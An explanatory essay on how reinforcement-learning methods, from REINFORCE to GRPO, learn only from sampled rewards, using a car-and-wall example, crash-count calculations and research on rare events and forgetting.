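# Avoiding Bad Outcomes Without Experiencing Them: Human Foresight and Trial-and-Error Learning

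## What is the claim about crashing, and what terms does it rest on?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. It tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and robots that handle objects. Programs trained this way usually get a great many bad scores before they improve, a problem that people seem largely to escape. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of the AI company OpenAI, drew this contrast in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) while explaining policy gradients, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that most researchers then preferred. He remarked that he did not have to go through "crashing my car into a wall a few hundred times" before he slowly began to avoid it.

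Karpathy made two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that a policy-gradient method must actually receive a reward, and receive it very often, before its behaviour shifts towards the moves that earned it. This is a mathematical claim that anyone can check against the learning rule. The second is that people have an abstract model of the world that lets them work out what will probably bring reward or harm without having experienced either. This claim is about psychology, and it could be false even if he was right about the method.

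Karpathy's wording is more careful than the image of the wall suggests. He wrote that people *can* figure out what is *likely*, so they may still fail or guess wrong. He also wrote that they need not have experienced the particular event, which is a much weaker claim than saying they need no experience at all. "A few hundred" is a figure of speech rather than a count of crashes.

### A car, a wall and two choices

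In a simple example, a learner controls a car rolling towards a wall and chooses once whether to brake or keep going. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which means from situations to what the learner does in them. Here the mapping gives each choice a probability, such as 50% for braking and 50% for keeping going. Adjustable numbers called *parameters* set these probabilities. One parameter is enough for this car, while a neural network that works from camera pictures can easily have a million. Learning here means changing the parameters.

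An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete approach to the wall, from the start until the car stops or crashes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, says that an episode ends when the system reaches a terminal state, and a new one can then begin from a fresh starting point. Here, that means starting again with an undamaged car, which is free in a simulator, but on a real road a crashed car has to be repaired or replaced first.

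The *reward* is the number that scores the outcome. Suppose that stopping short of the wall earns +1 and hitting it earns −1; a negative reward is a *penalty*. Whoever sets up the problem picks these numbers, and they are all the learner has to tell good from bad. Its aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible. If p is the probability of braking, and braking always works, the expected reward is

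p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is highest when the learner always brakes. Someone who can see the formula has the answer at once. The learner cannot see it, and has only the scores from the approaches it has made so far.

A *policy gradient* method runs the policy, scores the results, and shifts the policy's parameters to make well-scored actions more likely and badly scored ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* states that, for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably settle on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The survey also notes that the estimate of which way to shift the parameters can be very noisy, so learning may be slow.

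In its basic form, trial-and-error learning is *model-free*, meaning that the learner works out what to do directly from rewards and never predicts what its actions will cause. A car that has learned this way brakes because braking has earned high rewards, and its parameters don't have to represent the fact that walls are solid. *Model-based* learning adds a predictor of how the surroundings will respond to an action. Researchers call this predictor a *world model* when the learner has acquired it from data. A model-based car predicts that it will crash if it keeps going and stop if it brakes, compares the two outcomes, and brakes.

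The difference shows up when the goal changes. Suppose a crash-test engineer now wants the car to hit the wall. The model-based learner can keep its predictions, change how it scores the outcomes, and drive into the wall. The model-free learner has a strong tendency to brake, which it has to unlearn through new scored attempts.

A model can prevent the first crash only if it is right about walls before the first approach. If it could learn about walls only by hitting them, the learner would still have to crash. Karpathy's claim about people therefore depends heavily on *prior knowledge*, which is whatever a learner brings to its first attempt at a task, whether inherited, taught or learned elsewhere.

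### Two hundred thousand games of Pong

Karpathy's example was a working program that learned to play the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. The program had two actions, up and down. It received +1 when the ball got past the opponent, −1 when it missed the ball, and 0 at every other moment. Nobody programmed in the rules or the concept of a ball.

A frame of the game consists of 100,800 numbers. Karpathy's published code crops and shrinks this to an 80-by-80 grid and subtracts the previous frame from the current one, so the network receives mostly what has moved. The network, which has about 1.28 million parameters, turns the grid into a single number, the probability of moving up. The program then picks the move at random using that probability.

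To show how a score affects individual moves, Karpathy imagined a batch of 100 games, each 200 frames long, of which the program wins 12. Training makes all 2,400 moves in the won games slightly more likely and all 17,600 moves in the lost games slightly less likely, even though some of those were good moves. If the program returned the ball well at frame 50 and missed it at frame 150, the good return becomes less likely too. Good returns turn up in wins more often than bad ones do, so these errors mostly average out, but only over thousands of games.

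Karpathy used "game" to mean a single point. An episode is a whole match, which runs until one side has 21 points, and the program adjusted its parameters after every ten matches. After three nights on a laptop, it had played about 8,000 episodes, or roughly 200,000 games, and made about 800 adjustments. By then it played slightly better than the built-in opponent. Since it started out moving at random and finished only a little ahead, about half of those games, and probably more, must have ended in a penalty.

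The exact count depends on details of the set-up. In the comments under the code, one user who reran it with larger adjustments reported that the network still lost by about five points a match after 12,000 episodes. The same user reported that it was about three points ahead after 10,000 episodes when more of the picture's edge was cropped, so that it no longer trained on frames where the ball had already passed the paddle. The user said luck might explain some of the gain.

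A person needs to be told only that they move this paddle up and down and have to get the ball past the other player. As Karpathy pointed out, this instruction can leave a lot out because the listener already expects the ball to bounce and not teleport, assumes the opponent is trying to win, and understands what it means to control a paddle. A person can use this knowledge to plan. The opponent is slow, so a steep shot should beat it. The trained program learned much the same shot by trial and error. It waits, dashes to meet the ball with the very edge of the paddle, sends it off steeply, and scores several points in a row that way. Planning and trial and error can produce the same behaviour, but trial and error loses far more points along the way.

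Pong gives the player frequent rewards. Karpathy's harder case was *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, where the player has to climb down, fetch a key and open a door. A person who sees the key understands that it will be useful, but a program that tries moves at random dies in 99% of its attempts, by his account, and almost never reaches the reward it could learn from.

Karpathy did not think people always had the advantage. If someone scrambled the pixels of every frame in the same way, people would probably fail at Pong, but his program would do exactly as well as before, because a fully connected network like his has no built-in information about which pixels are next to each other. People would also have great difficulty discovering a fixed but arbitrary scoring rule, and policy gradients would likely do much better. Karpathy tested none of this on human players, but the point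 about the network follows from how he built it. These thought experiments also suggest that the human advantage comes from knowing a lot about ordinary objects and games, which helps only as long as the task resembles them. A driver who recognises a wall will brake for it, but if the danger were a coloured light whose meaning nobody had explained, the driver might have to learn from the scores too.

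Karpathy added that policy gradients would quite easily beat people at games with frequent rewards, where precision and fast reflexes matter more than long-term planning. Deep Q-learning, a related method, had by then scored far above the human baseline at *Pinball* and *Breakout*.

### The same contrast in cognitive science

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made the comparison at much greater length some weeks before Karpathy's essay, and Karpathy recommended its analysis to his readers. Its example was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes and dies on contact with various hazards. The machine in the comparison was the Deep Q-Network (DQN). Like Karpathy's program, DQN is model-free, but instead of using policy gradients, it estimates the long-run reward of each available action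 and picks the action with the highest estimate.

The DQN trained on about 924 hours of play, yet in a controlled test it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer with about two hours of practice. By the time Lake and colleagues wrote, improved versions had reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but learning was still slow. The version that reached 83% stood at about 46% after 231 hours, and after two hours it was barely above random play. Two of the authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched or beat the gamer's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. That test was informal, and both players knew what they hoped to find, so the exact times shouldn't be given much weight. But even if those times were well off, there would still be a gap of hundreds of hours.

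Lake and colleagues' closest parallel to the car and the wall is the deadly birds in *Frostbite*. Someone who watches an expert play sees the expert avoid the birds. The best explanation is that the expert believes they are dangerous, so the viewer can conclude that they probably are, without having died once. The viewer's knowledge comes from the expert, who may well have died several times to get it. Lake and colleagues also noted that a novice may guess wrong and mistake the fish, which earn points, for a hazard.

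They also asked what happens when the goal changes, as in the crash-test version of the car. A competent player told to get the lowest possible score, or to die as quickly as possible, can do so with little or no further practice, while the DQN would need retraining. They took this as a sign that people hold a model of the game separately from their current goal in it.

A reviewer of the draft by Lake and colleagues objected that the comparison of hours was unfair because people and the DQN were solving different tasks. A person comes to *Frostbite* after years of related problems, the reviewer argued, while the DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People never start from scratch, they said, and researchers need to explain what form this prior knowledge takes and how people acquire it. Lake and colleagues took no position on how much of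 it is inborn.

The reply is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from the numbers. They come from comparing a learning rule that starts with almost no knowledge to a person with a lifetime of experience, so we cannot tell from them how many failures the same rule would need if it started with more knowledge. The same objection applies to Karpathy's few hundred crashes.

Both works describe the machines of 2016, when Karpathy wrote that nothing came anywhere close to looking at a screen, noticing a key and a door, and concluding that the key was worth fetching. He was harsher about that period's research in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, where he called the years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep" and included early OpenAI in the criticism. His own project there was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard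 and mouse. He told Patel that it came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random gets rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers now train such agents on top of a large language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it receives any reward.

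## Why can a policy-gradient method learn only from outcomes it has sampled?

Karpathy claims that a policy-gradient method has to receive rewards before its behaviour changes. This follows from how the method calculates which way to shift its parameters. The derivation needs only the idea of a slope, which is how much one quantity changes when another changes by a small amount. A policy with many parameters has one slope for each, and the list of these slopes is the *gradient*.

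### From expected reward to a learning rule

Take the car and the wall again, with a single parameter θ that sets p, the probability of braking. A common choice is the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps p between 0 and 1 and makes it rise as θ rises. At θ = 0 the car brakes half the time. The expected reward J is each action's reward times its probability, added up:

J = π(brake) × r(brake) + π(go) × r(go)

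Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and r(a) is the reward that follows. The rewards don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when θ does:

slope of J = [slope of π(brake)] × r(brake) + [slope of π(go)] × r(go)

A learner that knew both rewards could compute this sum directly. Ours doesn't know them, and it can't estimate the sum just by acting and averaging the results, because that average weights each action by how often the policy picks it. The terms in the sum have no such weights.

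An identity about logarithms supplies them. The slope of log π(a) equals the slope of π(a) divided by π(a). Turned round, the slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of log π(a). With that substitution, and with the sum running over all actions,

slope of J = sum of π(a) × r(a) × [slope of log π(a)]

Every term is now weighted by π(a), so the sum is an average over the actions the policy picks. To estimate it, the learner runs the policy, multiplies the reward of each action it takes by the slope of that action's log-probability, and averages the results.

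For the car, the slope of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for braking and −p for keeping going. At p = 0.5, a safe stop contributes (+1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and a crash contributes (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5. Both raise θ and make braking more likely. For any p, the average of the two contributions, weighted by their probabilities, is 2p(1 − p). This equals the slope of the car's expected reward, which is 2p − 1 at a given p.

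Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general rule under the name REINFORCE. After each trial, the learner changes each parameter by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × [slope of the log-probability of the action taken]

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The baseline is a reference level, which we can leave at zero for now. Williams proved that the average change never points away from higher expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient if all parameters share one learning rate. In an episode with many actions, the learner adds up the slopes for all the actions and multiplies the total by the one final reward. A good return in a lost game of Pong therefore becomes less likely. Williams found this version especially slow, and wasn't surprised, since it spreads credit or blame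 evenly over all the learner's actions.

### What an untried crash contributes

The reward enters the rule as a plain number. The learner doesn't need the slope of the reward or any description of where rewards come from, and Williams suggested calling such methods "non-model-based". The rule can therefore be used very widely, even when the score jumps from +1 to −1 at the wall or when nobody can read the game's code. But the learner receives rewards only for actions it has taken, so a crash that never happened adds no term to the estimate.

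Suppose the car happens to brake on its first ten approaches to a wall, earning +1 each time. The wall is brick on one track and paper on another, where the car could drive through it and still earn +1. Because the car receives the same rewards on both tracks, it makes the same ten updates and becomes more likely to brake. On the brick track, this lowers the risk of a crash. A policy-gradient learner can therefore learn to avoid a wall it has never hit, but only because braking was rewarded, and it would learn the same behavior if the wall were harmless.

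The learner can also settle on the worse action by chance. Williams discussed a simple two-action version of the rule that always ends up choosing one action with certainty. There is some chance that this is the worse action, even though the rule's average update always favours the better one. If the wall had a gap that the car sometimes slipped through, a few early successes could make braking very rare. The car would then have almost no chance to learn that braking was better.

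More samples would not remove the difficulty entirely. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) analysed learners that receive the exact gradient without sampling. They used softmax policies, which extend the logistic function to more than two actions. For these policies, the slope for an action in a given situation is proportional to the product of how often the policy reaches that situation, how likely it is to take that action there, and how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. The exact gradient includes a crash that could happen but hasn't, weighted by its probability, whereas a sampled estimate includes it only once it happens. But if a policy never reaches any situation with a reward, even its exact gradient is zero, however bad the policy is.

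Agarwal and colleagues also built a chain of situations with a reward only at the far end. If the policy takes the right step less than a quarter of the time at each point, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. They noted that the difficulty comes from following the gradient. Some methods that explore deliberately can solve the same chain in a manageable number of attempts, although they too have to reach the end to find the reward.

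### What a baseline changes

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a safe stop and 0 for a crash, instead of +1 and −1. With a baseline of zero, the rule multiplies the update for a crash by 0, so the car learns only from its stops. With a baseline of 0.5, a stop has an *advantage* of +0.5 and a crash has an advantage of −0.5, so the car learns from both.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. Probabilities always add up to 1, so if one rises, the others must fall by the same total, and their slopes sum to zero. The baseline's contribution to the average update is the baseline times this sum, so it is also zero. For the car, the sum is p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0. Williams's proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action the learner has just taken. A running average of earlier rewards meets this condition. Williams had no theoretical basis for choosing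 between baselines, but in simulations something like a running average could greatly speed up learning.

The learner computes this average from rewards it has already received, so the average contains no information about outcomes the learner hasn't experienced. If the car has stopped safely every time, the average rises towards 1, the advantage of each further stop falls towards 0, and θ hardly changes, even though the car may still have a substantial probability of driving into the wall.

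### Groups of identical scores in language models

Developers train current language models with methods derived from the same rule. The model is the policy, each piece of text it adds is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. In a common set-up for maths, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts their average, 0.5, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread that is also 0.5 here. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

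If all four attempts score 0, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. *BV-Blend* (2026) gives a short proof that every advantage is 0 whenever the scores in a group are equal, whatever the score. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), such a group gives no reward-driven update "even if every response is unsafe". Under GRPO, a car that crashed in all eight attempts would learn nothing from them, because no attempt did better than the rest. Only an optional penalty, the KL term, can still change the model, by pulling it back towards a fixed reference version, usually the one it started from.

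In the same work on safety training, GRPO showed no learning on a set of 30 prompts. The researchers think this happened because the model often refused a harmful request in all eight attempts and received full marks each time. They didn't measure how many groups of eight were like this, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

This failure comes from comparing answers only within their group. *BV-Blend* proposes baselines that also draw on earlier results. If a baseline from earlier attempts were 0.25, eight failed answers would each score 0.25 below it, and the model could learn from them.

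When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the size of the update depends partly on how evenly they are split. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong scores, the size of the update on a question is the standard deviation of the group's scores multiplied by the contrast between its right and wrong answers. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 with four right answers, about 0.33 with one, and 0 with none.

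The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers follows from p, which here stands for the probability that a single answer is right. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give it for a group of G answers as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.01 and G = 8, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − 0.01^8 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. The other 92% of groups give no reward-driven update. The formula is the same if right and wrong are swapped, so if a model fails only once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of its groups would contain no failures to learn from.

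In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often models get no reward at all on a question. They tested two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, before and after one full pass of GRPO training.

| Model | Question set | No reward before training | No reward after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
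| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Taking more samples helps only up to a point. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers to each training question. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still gave no right answer to 46.6% of the questions, and an 8-billion-parameter model gave none to 25.8%. When they trained on only those questions, with groups of eight sampled answers, the smaller model's average score on four maths tests fell from 16.05% to 14.65%, while the larger model's rose slightly, from 18.24% to 19.43%.

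### How far one penalty can reach

A penalty in one situation also changes behaviour in others, because the situations share parameters. A learner therefore does not have to crash separately in every place where a crash is possible.

Suppose the car's policy uses three features: a large obstacle ahead, a grey surface and a brick pattern. Each feature has a parameter that starts at 0, and the sum of the parameters for the features present replaces θ. The car keeps going and hits a grey concrete wall. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the parameters for "obstacle" and "grey" each rise by 0.5. The car now brakes for a grey concrete wall with probability 73%. It brakes for its first brick wall with probability 62% instead of 50%, because a brick wall is also an obstacle. A neural network learns its own features, but a crash also affects its behaviour in new situations through shared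 parameters.

How much this saves depends on which features the situations share. If a glass wall triggers none of the three features, the car will still drive into it half the time. A cloud of steam might look like an obstacle and make the car brake for no reason. Results from language models are also uneven. In the comparison Xia and colleagues report, GRPO training on maths questions alone raised one small Llama model's average on two broader tests from 22.5% to 33.1%, but a larger Qwen model's only from 46.7% to 47.4%.

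A learner can also generalise about which attempts are worth making. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (*Goldilocks RL*, 2026) trained a small network on a model's recent results to predict which questions would produce a mix of right and wrong answers, including questions the model had never tried. On a large maths collection, five models trained on the chosen questions reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. This reduced wasted attempts, but the models still had to answer the chosen questions and receive scores.

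A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation. It lets a learner penalise an action before a bad outcome occurs. Suppose the car has crashed repeatedly after reaching the ten-metre mark at full speed, and its value function now gives −1 for that situation and 0 for the start of the track. If the car accelerates and reaches ten metres at full speed on its next run, the estimate drops from 0 to −1. The learner can then penalise the acceleration immediately, even if an engineer stops the car before it hits anything. Researchers call learning from such changes in prediction temporal-difference learning, and Williams described combining it with simpler learners as a widely used approach to delayed rewards.

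Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another method for training language models, learns a value function alongside the policy. Agrawal and colleagues explain that GRPO leaves out the value function because it takes a lot of memory and computation. A value function also learns from sampled outcomes, so before the first crash, its estimate for the ten-metre mark is only an initial guess.

A policy-gradient method can store a crash and learn from it several times. But the policy gradient is an average over actions the *current* policy would pick, and a stored crash comes from an older policy. The usual correction multiplies the stored action's contribution by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. If the car had a 50% chance of keeping going when it crashed and has a 10% chance now, the old crash counts for a fifth as much. PPO and GRPO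 both use this ratio, with limits on how far it can move the policy.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training language models for operations research, tested replay as a remedy for groups with identical scores. In the last quarter of a 200-update run, replay raised the model's unaided success on hard training questions from 4.4% to 37.8%. But a different remedy, which made fewer attempts at easy questions, had the best final accuracy.

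Guo and colleagues also found a use for stored failures. Their method takes a failed answer and adjusts the first 80% of its reasoning to make the known correct answer more likely. The model then continues from there, and the method keeps the continuations that reach the correct answer. Adding these to groups that had no correct answers brought the smaller model's average to 18.13%, compared with 14.65% under ordinary GRPO. The failures were useful only because the researchers could supply the correct answers.

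A designer can also penalise the approach to the wall. Suppose the car loses 0.1 points for each metre it comes inside a five-metre limit. It then loses 0.1 points for stopping four metres away and 0.2 for stopping three metres away, so it can learn to keep its distance because of the danger, without ever having crashed. But the designer already knew that walls were dangerous, found a way to measure distance, and turned that knowledge into a score. The score also has to be well designed, because if this penalty were the only reward, a car could get a perfect score by staying at the start.

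Language-model researchers add detail to rewards in similar ways. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* grades wrong answers by severity, so rewards can differ within a group even when every answer is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues used a second model to score each step of a solution. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on those step scores instead of right answers, the step scores rose but correctness barely changed. The model got 14.2% on a standard maths test, compared with 39.8% under ordinary GRPO. It got 41.6% when they used the step scores only for groups where every answer was wrong.

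Karpathy's "have to actually experience" is too strong if it means that the learner must hit every kind of wall. The information that walls are harmful has to reach the update as a difference in reward, but that difference can come from a real or simulated crash, a stored record, or a designer's penalty for getting too close. Shared parameters and value functions can then extend the information to situations the learner has never been in. A policy might also brake from the start because of how someone set its parameters beforehand, but then the policy-gradient rule didn't teach it to brake.

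## How many crashes does trial and error take?

For a car with one parameter, a few lines of algebra give the number of crashes. From here on, p is the probability of a crash rather than of braking. It depends on the parameter φ through the same logistic curve as before, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ)), so the car becomes safer as φ falls. A crash scores −C, a safe stop scores 0, the learning rate is a, and there is no baseline.

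Under the policy-gradient rule, a safe stop changes nothing, because its reward of 0 multiplies the update. A crash lowers φ by aC(1 − p). Crashes make up a fraction p of episodes, so φ falls by aCp(1 − p) per episode on average. On the logistic curve, a small change in φ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the average rate at which the crash probability changes, where t counts episodes:

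dp/dt = −aC p²(1 − p)²

Each episode adds p to the expected number of crashes. Adding these up while the crash probability falls from p₀ to p₁ gives

expected crashes = (1/aC) × [F(p₀) − F(p₁)], where F(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p)

Suppose aC = 0.1 and the car crashes half the time at first. F is 2 at a crash risk of 50% and about −3.59 at 1%, so the car crashes about 56 times before its risk falls to 1%. A similar calculation gives the number of episodes.

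| Crash probability reached | Crashes so far | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 130 |
| 1% | 56 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10,100 |
| 0.01% | 102 | 100,000 |

Each further tenfold reduction in risk takes about 23 more crashes and about ten times as many episodes. Once p is small, every crash lowers φ by almost exactly 0.1, which removes a little under a tenth of the remaining risk. At 1%, a crash brings the risk down to about 0.9%, and the next crash is about 110 episodes away. At 0.1%, a crash removes only a tenth as much risk and the wait for the next is ten times as long, which is why the formula contains p squared.

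The formula is a continuous approximation that treats learning as gradual, but the car learns only when it crashes. With steps this small, the approximation is off by only about one crash. The waits between crashes are random, so the number of episodes needed to reach 1% typically differs from the average by about 20%. Adding a baseline wouldn't change the average curve.

The count also depends heavily on the step size. With aC = 0.03, the car would need about 260 crashes to reach 0.1%, so Karpathy's "few hundred" is a reasonable figure even for this tiny problem.

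### Slow learning with exact gradients

The curve follows the average update, which a learner would use if it could compute the exact gradient, so bad luck in sampling can't be the only reason that learning is slow. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, with exact gradients and ordinary step sizes, the gap between a softmax policy's expected reward and the best possible one eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The car's crash probability fits this pattern, since it is about 1/(aCt) after many episodes.

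A bad starting policy can make learning much slower. Mei and colleagues gave an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. For a car, these could be a smooth stop, a jerky stop and a crash. Starting with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% for these actions, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 updates to escape an inferior action.

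Each action's parameter moves in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. At the second starting point, both kinds of stop are far better than average, but the jerky stop is five times as likely as the smooth one, so its parameter rises more than four times as fast. The car soon learns to avoid crashing by stopping jerkily. By then the smooth stop is so rare that its small advantage hardly moves the parameters. The car therefore needs most of the 7,000 updates to learn which of the two safe actions is better.

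Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, reran this case and again needed over 7,000 updates. In what they call self-trapping, bad actions lower the average reward, so a mediocre action that is already favoured scores above average and the updates reinforce it. Their alternative rule gives a bad action less weight the rarer it is, and it escaped from the same starting point much faster. In its extreme form, the rule ignores every action that is worse than average, so the car would learn only from its better attempts and not from crashes. Their proofs assume a separate parameter for each action. They also constructed a case with shared parameters in which the new rule can get stuck, although it still did better than the ordinary rule when they trained a small neural network on handwritten digits from bad starting points.

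Learning is far slower in the worst known cases. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. Even with exact gradients and a starting policy that favours no action, the number of updates needed grows faster than exponentially with how far ahead the learner has to look. The researchers designed the chain to be hard, so this result may not be typical.

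### Raising the penalty

The one-parameter car can learn from fewer crashes if the penalty for crashing is enormous. If the penalty is 200 times as large, so that aC = 20, the first crash lowers φ by 10 and cuts the crash probability from 50% to about 0.005%, so one crash is enough. The smooth formula would give less than one crash because it doesn't apply to steps this large.

The car still has to crash once before φ changes, however large the penalty C is, because every reward until then is 0. If the car starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing in each episode, it will drive for about a thousand episodes, on average, before the penalty has any effect.

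A step this large causes damage in a neural network because the same parameters serve many behaviours. The earlier car had separate parameters for a large obstacle, a grey surface and a brick pattern. If it hits a grey concrete wall and the penalty is 20 instead of 1, the parameters for "obstacle" and "grey" each rise by 10. The car will then brake for concrete walls, but it will also have a 99.995% chance of braking on an empty grey road. It can learn that the road is safe only by driving on, which it will do about once in 22,000 approaches.

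In theory, large steps needn't stop the basic rule from finding the best action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the rule eventually finds it with any constant learning rate, because its updates shrink as the policy nears certainty and it never settles on one action for good. The proof covers a single repeated choice, with a separate parameter for each action and no two actions equally good on average. It also doesn't limit how long learning takes, so a car could still sit on an empty road for all 22,000 approaches in an attempt.

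Learners do become too cautious in practice, even without enormous penalties. In the driving experiments of *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), one simulated car that learned from simple crash penalties had a fairly low collision rate, but it covered only about 14 metres per episode and completed 26% of its route, because hardly moving was an easy way to avoid hitting anything. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) trained an indoor robot on a dataset in which a tenth of the samples came from collisions, but cut that share to 1.5% when updating the robot's value estimates so that failures wouldn't dominate training and make the robot too conservative.

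Some methods also cancel out the size of the penalty. GRPO, for example, divides by the spread of the scores, so if crashing is the only thing that changes the score, a penalty of 1,000 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1.

A designer may still need a huge penalty when avoiding crashes competes with other rewards. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car learning to overtake. An ordinary attempt scores between −1 and 1, and an accident scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected reward by pr. Unless r is much larger than 1/p, the car may score better by overtaking recklessly, because the extra successes outweigh the rare accidents. To limit accidents to one in a billion attempts, r has to be far more than a billion.

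But the variance of the reward grows roughly as pr², which would then also be far more than a billion, making the gradient extremely hard to estimate. A baseline doesn't solve this, because it is just as hard to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system.

### Learning from rare events

Suppose a crash, or any other event, happens in a fraction q of episodes. The chance of seeing none in N episodes is

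(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−Nq)

If q = 0.1%, the chance of no crash is 37% over 1,000 episodes and 5% over 3,000. A car that has completed 1,000 episodes without a crash could therefore easily have a crash rate of one in a thousand.

If the learner estimates q by counting crashes, the typical error as a fraction of q is about 1/√(Nq). Nq is the expected number of crashes, so the accuracy depends only on how many crashes the learner has seen. The error is about 32% after 10 crashes and 10% after 100, which take about 100,000 episodes when q is 0.1%. The gradient estimate for the one-parameter car has the same relative error. Increasing C doesn't reduce it, because C scales the signal and the noise equally.

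Information theory gives another way to measure this. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a car starts out crashing half the time, learning whether it crashed gives 1 bit per episode. Once it crashes only 0.1% of the time, nearly every episode ends in a safe stop, as expected, so learning the outcome gives about 0.011 bits on average. It then takes about 90 episodes to get as much information as one gave at the start.

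Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of safety-critical events is a root cause of why automated vehicles are hard to make safe. They distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows so fast that data become sparse. In the curse of rarity, data may be plentiful, but almost none of it contains safety-critical events. As these events become rarer, the gradient estimate gets noisier relative to its size and may move learning in the wrong direction.

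By their estimate, a vehicle as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles per fatality. By the error formula, measuring that rate to within 10% would require about 100 fatalities over 10 billion miles.

Liu and Feng propose training only on the critical events. If one sample in a million is critical and the rest contribute nothing on average, leaving out the rest reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million, under a simplifying assumption about how the noise is spread. The hard part is deciding which events are critical. Liu and Feng point out that the data must include near misses, in which the vehicle's actions prevented a crash, as well as crashes. Otherwise, the learner can't weigh the penalties for failing against the rewards for avoiding a crash.

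*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) supports this approach. It trained driving planners on existing data and gave more weight to critical situations. In simulation, every weighting method tested greatly reduced collisions and off-road driving compared with equal weighting. Weighting by the model's uncertainty, or by how unusual the expert driver's action was, improved basic safety more than weighting by hand-written rules. Weighting the data this way makes much better use of rare events, but only those already in the data.

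### Forgetting a disaster

A neural network can forget what it learned from a crash, unlike the one-parameter car. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed this with the Deep Q-Network, the value-learning method from the *Frostbite* comparison. In a toy game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The network quickly learned to avoid the fall, but as training went on, it began to move uphill wherever it was and fell again. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the network's failures settled at a constant rate above zero.

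Lipton and colleagues traced this to the network's success. Once a policy avoids the edge, situations near the edge become a tiny share of the training data, and updates for other situations can overwrite what the network learned about them. A bigger penalty doesn't fix this, because the program trains on a store of recent experience. Once the old falls drop out of it, their penalties no longer affect the updates.

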